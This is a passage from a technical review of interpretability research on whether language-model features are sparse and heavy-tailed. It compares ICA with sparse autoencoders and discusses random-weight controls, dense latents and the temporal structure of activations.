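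Kurtosis may be linked to interpretability partly because people recognize local patterns easily. For each component, Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens the model needed to reproduce a strong activation. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that responds to one word is easier to label from a list of examples than one that depends on a paragraph. Ranking directions by kurtosis therefore favours narrow, local features over broad ones that may be just as important in the model.

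### Using the components

Liu and Han also tested the components on two tasks from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. In sparse probing, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text, such as whether a news article is about world affairs, from only a few components. Across eight datasets, ICA did about as well as public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA.

The comparison with PCA is the most relevant to non-Gaussianity. Yamagiwa and colleagues explain that FastICA starts with the PCA axes, rescales them to equal variance and rotates them. Its advantage over PCA should therefore come largely from choosing the rotation to maximize non-Gaussianity. A random rotation would also have been a useful control, because PCA axes could be unusually poor at this task.

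In the other task, the researchers set the components most associated with a class to zero and measured the effect on classifiers for that class and for others. ICA did better than the autoencoders when the researchers removed a small or moderate number of components, because its edits changed the intended classifier more and the others relatively little. The autoencoders matched or overtook ICA at larger numbers. The largest setting, 500, affects a large part of ICA's set, which has at most 768 components for GPT-2 Small, or 1,536 if the two signs count separately, as they did here. Liu and Han warn that scores on this task can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

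These results show that the directions are useful, but a direction can help a classifier without being one of the model's own features. For example, a component that combines several related features could do well on a broad category such as world news.

### How far ICA and sparse autoencoders agree

If ICA and the autoencoder both recover the model's features, their directions should coincide. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the autoencoder decoder direction closest to its writing direction. In the audited sample, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models. The best matches were between 0.68 and 0.75, and the worst were between 0.08 and 0.10.

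This is well above chance, since the closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. But at a cosine of 0.44, the nearest decoder direction accounts for only about a fifth of the component's squared length. Such a match can still be meaningful. The component for "after" had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest latent, which was the most active latent on the component's strongest example. In each model, however, the latent nearest to the worst-matched component was inactive on that component's strongest example.

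The two methods also behaved differently within a sentence about a visit to a bank. The strongest autoencoder latents mostly peaked at a single token. Several ICA components varied more smoothly, and one stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". ICA has no threshold that sets weak activations to zero, so even its heavy-tailed components need not be inactive on most tokens.

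### Features that ICA cannot recover

The most serious limit is that standard ICA, by assumption, returns at most as many components as the data have dimensions. If a model stores 100,000 features in 768 dimensions, at least 99,232 of them would have no component of their own. Liu and Han acknowledge this and present ICA as a first look that takes little compute rather than a replacement for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries can be much larger than the number of dimensions.

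Superposition affects the components that ICA does return as well. No single direction can separate a feature completely from all the others when there are more features than dimensions. The most non-Gaussian directions then tend to follow features that combine a high kurtosis with a large share of the variance, plus whatever else overlaps with them. One GPT-2 component with an excess kurtosis of 6.7 received the label "Water, Removed", which may be two unrelated features in one direction. (The second expert shortened it to "water token".)

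Recovering more features than dimensions requires assuming more than that the features are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Methods such as sparse autoencoders also assume that few features are active at once. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) notes that how few depends on how much the features' directions overlap. These methods therefore require sparsity, whereas ICA's results can support or contradict it.

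ICA's assumption that features are independent is a problem even without superposition. Whitening forces ICA's components to be exactly uncorrelated over the data, but features of text often occur together. If a model had correlated features for December and Christmas, ICA could not recover both exactly as separate components.

### Other reasons for a direction to be non-Gaussian

The converse claim also fails if something other than a sparse feature makes a direction non-Gaussian, as is likely for several of the audited components. One GPT-2 component, with an excess kurtosis of 11, marked positions early in a document. A Qwen component with an excess of 184 seemed to respond to a memorized string of code, but the annotators had low confidence in that label, and a string repeated many times in a small collection of documents could produce such a heavy tail by itself. A Gemma component with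 an excess of 75 responded to apostrophes, but nobody could identify the pattern.

The only component with negative excess kurtosis had no clear meaning either. Its value of −1.1 is close to the −1.2 of a uniform distribution. ICA could also find two equally common clusters of tokens, or an always-active variable with a skewed distribution, even in data with no sparse features.

Rare tokens with very long vectors remain a possible cause even after scaling. Scaling removes their length but not their direction, and the first tokens of different texts tend to share the same outlier coordinates. Activations along a direction in which only first tokens point would be extremely heavy-tailed. In the settings of *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* (Liu and Han, 2026), every text starts with a special token and the sample covers all token positions, so such a component could appear there.

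### Finding non-Gaussian directions by chance

A search over enough directions will find some that look non-Gaussian even in pure noise. Suppose the whitened data are n Gaussian vectors, one per token, each with d coordinates and a length of about √d. A direction that points at one of these vectors gives its token an activation of about √d, which adds about d²/n to the kurtosis. With a million tokens, this is only 0.6 for GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, but 5.3 for the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B. Seven of the 50 audited Gemma components had an excess kurtosis below 5.3.

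Auddy and Yuan prove that this can make the method fail entirely. If n is below some constant times d², the direction with the highest kurtosis in the sample is almost perpendicular to every true source. They also prove that a broad class of fast algorithms needs roughly d² samples in the worst case, though slower methods could succeed with a number proportional to d. A million tokens is about 1.7 times d² for GPT-2 Small but a fifth of d² for a full fit to Gemma. Tokens from the same document are also not independent, which reduces the effective sample size.

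These results apply to ICA Lens only by analogy, because it uses log cosh rather than kurtosis. An activation of 48 (√2,304) on one token adds about 0.00005 to the average of log cosh over a million tokens, so a single token has little influence. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the sources' kurtosis, and very heavy-tailed sources may be easier to find.

*ICA Lens* compared the kurtosis of its directions only with that of 32,768 random directions per layer. Random directions show the kurtosis of a typical direction, but ICA searches all possible directions for non-Gaussian ones, so a fair baseline must search as well. Fitting ICA to Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much non-Gaussianity the search finds in noise. Measuring the kurtosis of the fitted directions on new documents would show how much of their non-Gaussianity persists. It would also be fairer to draw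 the random directions after whitening, because before whitening a few high-variance directions can dominate every projection.

The tests on new sentences are better evidence against chance. A direction that happened to point at a few unusual tokens would be unlikely to respond to "after" in sentences written later but not to "when" in the same place. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 121 components whose labels the second expert fully supported. The tests don't show whether each component is a single feature of the model or a mixture of related ones.

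## Whether the features found in language models are sparse

Nobody has an independent list of a language model's features, so researchers have to estimate the features before they can count how often each one fires. Their usual methods, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders, assume that the features are sparse. To test whether many features have low firing rates, researchers have to separate the sparsity that the method imposes from any that the features already had.

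### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse coding looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, that can rebuild every activation vector from only a few directions at a time. Deng and colleagues do this by minimizing

‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁,

averaged over many activation vectors x. The columns of Φ are the directions, and α lists the strength of each direction in x, which cannot be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero.

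Finding the best α for each vector takes an optimization of its own. A sparse autoencoder learns a shortcut:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line, the encoder, computes the latents z in one step. The second, the decoder, uses them to build x̂, an approximation of x. The function σ sets most latents to zero, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of doing this. The original design uses a ReLU and penalizes the sum of the latents, as sparse coding does. TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token over a batch. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when it falls below a threshold learned for that latent.

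A latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is above zero. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. The average firing rate was 0.44% for latents that reappeared in nearly every training run, and 0.18% for latents that reappeared in almost none. On/off features with these rates would have kurtoses of about 225 and 554, respectively.

### Sparsity by construction

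The researchers set k to 64, which fixed the average firing rate over all latents at 64/16,384, or 0.39%, whatever the activations were like, so these rates are not direct evidence of sparse features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point: "TopK sets L0 by construction", where L0 is the number of active latents. With twice as many latents and the same k, the average rate would halve without any change in the language model.

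A penalty leaves the number of active latents free, but it also produces sparse latents from data that are not sparse. Suppose that the activation u along one direction is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the other directions in the dictionary are perpendicular to it. The strength that minimizes (u − α)² + λα is

α = max(u − λ/2, 0).

The penalty thus acts like the negative bias of a ReLU neuron, which can turn a Gaussian input into a sparse, heavy-tailed output. If λ is 4, for example, the latent fires on only 2.3% of tokens. A low firing rate or a high kurtosis among the latents is therefore not enough to show that the model's features are sparse. Evidence of sparsity requires a sparse description that fits the activations better than it fits suitable control data.

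Even a good fit can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extreme activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. Sparse latents can also combine to form that direction in many ways, so each training run does it differently. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

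Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The share of the top 50 latents that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. So many of the most important latents in the ordinary autoencoders seem to have been pieces of one large component. The firing rate of such a piece depends on how a particular run divided the component, so it is not the firing rate of any feature.

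### Comparison with Gaussian data

To compare sparsity between language models and synthetic data, Deng and colleagues used the normalized loss. This is the loss that sparse coding minimizes, divided by λ times the average size of the largest coefficient. If the reconstruction is perfect, it is roughly the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. For example, coefficients of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8/4 = 2. The measure is therefore like a count of active features that gives weak ones less weight. An imperfect reconstruction raises the normalized loss.

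They first tried the measure on sparse data generated from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions. It followed the true, weighted number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also tried three kinds of data without sparse features. The most relevant was a set of Gaussian vectors rescaled so that their lengths followed a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. These data are heavy-tailed in every direction, but no direction is sparse. The number of nonzero coefficients did not reliably distinguish them from sparse data, but the normalized loss clearly did, so the measure responds to something more specific than heavy tails.

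For language models, Deng and colleagues first examined the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories, and the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo family. The normalized loss was much lower than for Gaussian data in every model, and the sparse decomposition explained over 90% of the variance. Some directions had clear meanings. For example, the three strongest in GPT-2's embedding of "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

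This is good evidence that the embeddings have more structure than a standard Gaussian, but it has two problems as a measurement of firing rates. Each vocabulary token counts once, as in the ICA study of word embeddings, so the result does not measure how often a feature is active in text. The standard Gaussian also has the same variance in every direction, unlike real embeddings. Samples from a Gaussian with most of its variance in a few directions would need only a few large coefficients too, so a fairer control would have the same covariance as the embeddings.

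The measurements in later layers do use running text, 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, but cover only four small BERT models. All the layers counted as sparse. The embeddings were the sparsest, and sparsity declined with depth before rising again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect many higher-level features and the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction. However, they used the same λ for every layer of a model. The measure is independent of the scale of the activations only if λ changes with that scale, so differences in scale could account for part of the pattern.

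Their warning that sparse data look Gaussian when features far outnumber dimensions applies here too. The measure worked with eight features per dimension, the most they tried, but worked less well with 20 active features in 64 dimensions. A language model could have far more than eight features per dimension, so although a low normalized loss is evidence for sparsity, a high one would be only weak evidence against it.

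### Sparsity in the text

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any sparse structure in its activations must come from its input or its architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such models as a control. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with randomized weights. Some versions had all their weights randomized, and another kept the trained embeddings.

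Like Cunningham and colleagues, they scored each latent by how well a language model's description of it predicted which tokens activated it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The two versions differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

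Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with a new Gaussian vector every time the token occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance. In the largest model, all these autoencoders allowed 32 active latents out of 262,144. The average firing rate was therefore at most 0.012% for the trained model, the random models and the noise, so it could not have been used to distinguish them.

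One explanation is that random networks preserve sparsity already present in their input. If an input vector is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change, but the same features are active on the same tokens with the same strengths. Text is also already sparse when it enters a transformer. Each position holds exactly one token from the vocabulary, so its embedding has one active feature out of perhaps 50,000. A token that makes up 0.1% of the corpus gives a feature that fires 0.1% of the time, even if the embeddings are random.

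The results with noise support this explanation, because the noise removed the link between a token and its vector. The number of different tokens that activate each latent also supports it. Latents in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model had learned more abstract features.

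The other explanation is that random networks create sparsity. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial sparse data and on Gaussian data with the same mean and spread. At the same reconstruction quality, the latents were much sparser for the sparse data. The difference became much smaller when both kinds of data first passed through a random two-layer MLP. This suggests that the MLP's output is fairly sparse whatever its input. The nonlinearity is a plausible cause, since a ReLU can turn Gaussian inputs into heavy-tailed outputs. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the sparsity in transformers each explanation accounts for.

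Neither explanation implies that the features of trained models are dense. The experiment shows that sparse, interpretable latents can describe the words in the text rather than anything the model has learned. This is a weaker objection to the claim about heavy tails than to the use of autoencoders, because a feature for a rare word is sparse and heavy-tailed whether or not the model had to learn it.

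Language may be unusual in this respect. Heap and colleagues point out that concepts such as "serendipitous" appear rarely in text, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare on the board. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

### What training adds

If a direction reflects the model's activations rather than chance in how the autoencoder was trained, a second autoencoder should also find it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. They counted two latents as the same if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they did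 the same with a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated interpretation could still give high scores.

Training thus creates reproducible directions that a model with random weights lacks, possibly because of the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. It has 50,257 tokens, about three times the number of latents, so autoencoders trained on a random model could divide the tokens among the latents in many equally good ways. A trained model relates the tokens to each other, which may leave fewer good solutions.

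The stable latents also mattered more for the reconstruction and the model's predictions. On average, they fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones, so the most reliable latents were not the rarest. The rarest features may still be real, because an autoencoder has fewer examples from which to learn them. The unstable latents typically responded to punctuation or word fragments. In an artificial dataset where several features shared a two-dimensional plane, the autoencoders found the plane but learned different directions within it.

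*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar contrast without autoencoders, looking for features directly in the coordinates of language models. Of 175 features, none passed the detection threshold in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. The untrained models still scored above the chance level of 0.5, at 0.60 to 0.68, while the trained ones scored 0.76 to 0.84. The researchers attribute the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings that survive random projections, which is consistent with the idea that random networks preserve structure from the text.

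### How well autoencoders recover known features

Even when data are sparse, a sparse autoencoder's latents may not be the features that generated the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The firing rates ranged from about one in 300,000 to 6%. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

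All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features fire on more than about 3% of the vectors, while half of all features fire on fewer than one in 2,000. The recovered features would therefore make the full set seem much less sparse than it is. This bias is opposite to the one from the sparsity limit, so it is hard to say whether the latents of a real model fire too rarely or too often.

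The results were even more uneven on an easier dataset, in which every feature fired 0.625% of the time. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. With 32 features per dimension, each feature accounts for only about 3% of the variance along its own direction. By the formula for sums, it adds less than 0.5 to the excess kurtosis along that direction, although its own kurtosis is in the hundreds. TopK's success shows that a method can recover sparse features that kurtosis would barely reveal. It also shows that the data still contained the necessary information, so the other designs failed because of how they work.

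Imperfect latents can still contain useful information about the true directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used the decoder of a TopK autoencoder as the starting point for a slower sparse coding method on synthetic data. The decoder initially scored 0.87 for recovering the true features, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary. The method reached 0.94 within 5 rounds when it started from the decoder, but needed about 50 when it started from the random dictionary.

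### Random directions in real models

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. In one variant, they fixed the decoder directions at random values, so only the encoder could learn when to use them. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so the patterns of activity were largely random. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

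The soft-frozen variant scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. The table shows other results for the BatchTopK design. Classification uses a single latent to detect a property such as sentiment, and editing measures how well changing the latents alters one fact without affecting others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
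|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. The trained autoencoders also did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

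Soft-frozen directions can still move far enough from their random starting points to pick up features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting point, but a direction can pick up a feature without coinciding with it. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, the typical cosine between random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B is about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn. The close match in interpretability is therefore compatible with the autoencoder having learned a good deal about the features.

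All the variants in the table had an average of 160 active latents out of 73,728, so here too the firing rates can't show whether the features are sparse. The explained variance is more informative. It was 85% for learned directions and 57% for frozen random ones, even though the researchers had drawn the random directions to match the covariance of real activations. This suggests that the activations have structure beyond their covariance, which purely Gaussian data would not have. A stronger test would train the same autoencoder on Gaussian data with that covariance, since training could also improve on random directions when the data is Gaussian.

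Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, found a much larger advantage for learned latents. Their task was to match items between different formal systems, such as a theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4 and its counterpart in another proof assistant. They encoded each item with an autoencoder, gave more weight to latents that fired on few items, and ranked the candidates by similarity. As a control, they used a random dictionary with the same number of latents, the same sparsity and the same weighting. A score of 1 means that the correct match always came first:

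| Matching task, Gemma 2 9B | Original activations | Random dictionary, weighted | Learned latents, unweighted | Learned latents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The random dictionary did worse than the original activations on every task, so sparsity alone did not help. The classification results probably differ because the task is different. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, a classifier that can pick the best of 73,728 latents will often find a random one that works by luck. Matching compares all the latents at once, so it depends less on luck.

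The weighting mattered as much as the learned directions. Without it, the learned latents did worse than the original activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. The rarer latents seem to carry much of the information that identifies an item, while the common ones obscure it, which fits the idea that many meaningful features are rare. However, Yang and colleagues counted how many of the items activated each latent, not how many tokens of ordinary text did, and the autoencoder had already imposed sparsity. Their result is therefore better evidence that the learned directions are meaningful than that the underlying features rarely fire.

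### Features that fire often

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens despite the pressure towards sparsity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that ranking latents by firing frequency selected ones that were always on, and that the top token for every one of the "most interpretable" latents was "the". Such latents could be failures of training, or the model itself could have dense features.

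*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense latents, defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are only a by-product of training. The researchers trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. If dense latents were only a by-product of training, they should have appeared in both cases. They therefore reflect something in particular directions of the residual stream.

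Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that takes both signs. Each latent's firing rate therefore understates how often the direction is active. For example, if the activation along a direction is Gaussian with mean zero and each latent represents one sign, each latent fires half the time and has a kurtosis of 5.4, while the direction is always active and has a kurtosis of 3.

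The researchers identified functions for some of the dense latents:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some latents in early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- Some latents in the last layers affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. Removing them changed the spread of the predicted probabilities, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the normalization fixed.
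- Others in the last layers raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

A model would need such information all the time, because it has to know how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop, and every prediction has some uncertainty. These features are counterexamples to the idea that all features are sparse, although Elhage, Lasenby and Olah claimed only that many are.

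Another group of latents, mostly in the middle layers, seems to track the current subject of a text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Strengthening one latent of such a pair often steered the model's continuation towards the matching subject in that document. A language model that compared the continuations with examples rated 2–5% of them unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53–80% when they came from other documents. If these latents do serve as a kind of register, they are active often because what they represent changes with the context, and each subject they mark could still be rare.

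Almost all latents are sparse, but the few dense ones account for a noticeable share of the activity. In one of the last layers, the 21 dense latents linked to letters made up 20% of all the dense ones, which implies about 105 in total. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active on a given token.

The number of dense latents rose in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, whereas Deng and colleagues found that BERT's activations became sparser again towards the end. These results need not conflict, because the normalized loss measures how many features are active in total, which can fall while a few of them become active more often. The models also differ, since Gemma predicts the next token and BERT fills in missing ones.

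The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. No current test can reliably distinguish such a mixture from a single dense feature. Because dense latents are often active together, an autoencoder could also find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it.

### Features that persist through a text

Standard autoencoders treat every token separately, although neighbouring tokens have much in common. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to a statistical assumption. Minimizing the reconstruction error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable latents, given a prior belief about how they are distributed. For the penalty λ‖z‖₁, this prior is proportional to

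exp(−λz)

for each latent z, independently for every latent and every token. This is an exponential distribution, which has a kurtosis of 9. The method thus assumes heavy tails from the start. It also assumes that a latent's activity on one token is unrelated to its activity on the next, and that the number of active latents stays roughly the same throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of two language models violate these assumptions. They estimated the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at each position over many texts, and it rose steadily with position. They also approximated each activation vector as a combination of the vectors at up to 100 preceding tokens, which explained as much as 80% of the variance. In a model with 2,000 dimensions, 100 unrelated vectors would explain about 5%. Most of a typical vector therefore carries over from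 the context.

An autoencoder with a fixed limit on active latents can misrepresent such activations. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit is no higher than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, even nearby points must activate different sets of latents. The autoencoder then splits a smooth structure into regions. For example, a model might represent position in a text as a steadily rising quantity, which has a kurtosis of only 1.8. If an autoencoder divides this quantity into 20 equal ranges with one on/off latent each, every latent fires on 5% of tokens and has a kurtosis of about 18, which makes the latents sparse and heavy-tailed even though the feature is neither.

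Persistence also complicates the idea of a firing rate. A feature for French text might be active on 1% of a corpus because it is active on every token of one document in a hundred. Its kurtosis over the corpus is 98, the same as for an on/off feature for a word that appears on 1% of tokens, since kurtosis ignores the order of the tokens. But the French feature is sparse only across documents. Within each document it is always on or always off, so a sample from a few long documents could give almost any firing rate.

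Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which requires only part of each activation vector to be sparse. It first predicts as much of the vector as it can from the preceding tokens, then applies a sparse code to the remainder, which contains what is new at that token. In their tests, the predictable part followed slow changes such as the events of a story, which standard autoencoders captured poorly. Automated methods could interpret the latents from the remainder in the usual way. If this division is right, sparsity describes what each token adds to a model's activations better than it describes the activations as a whole.
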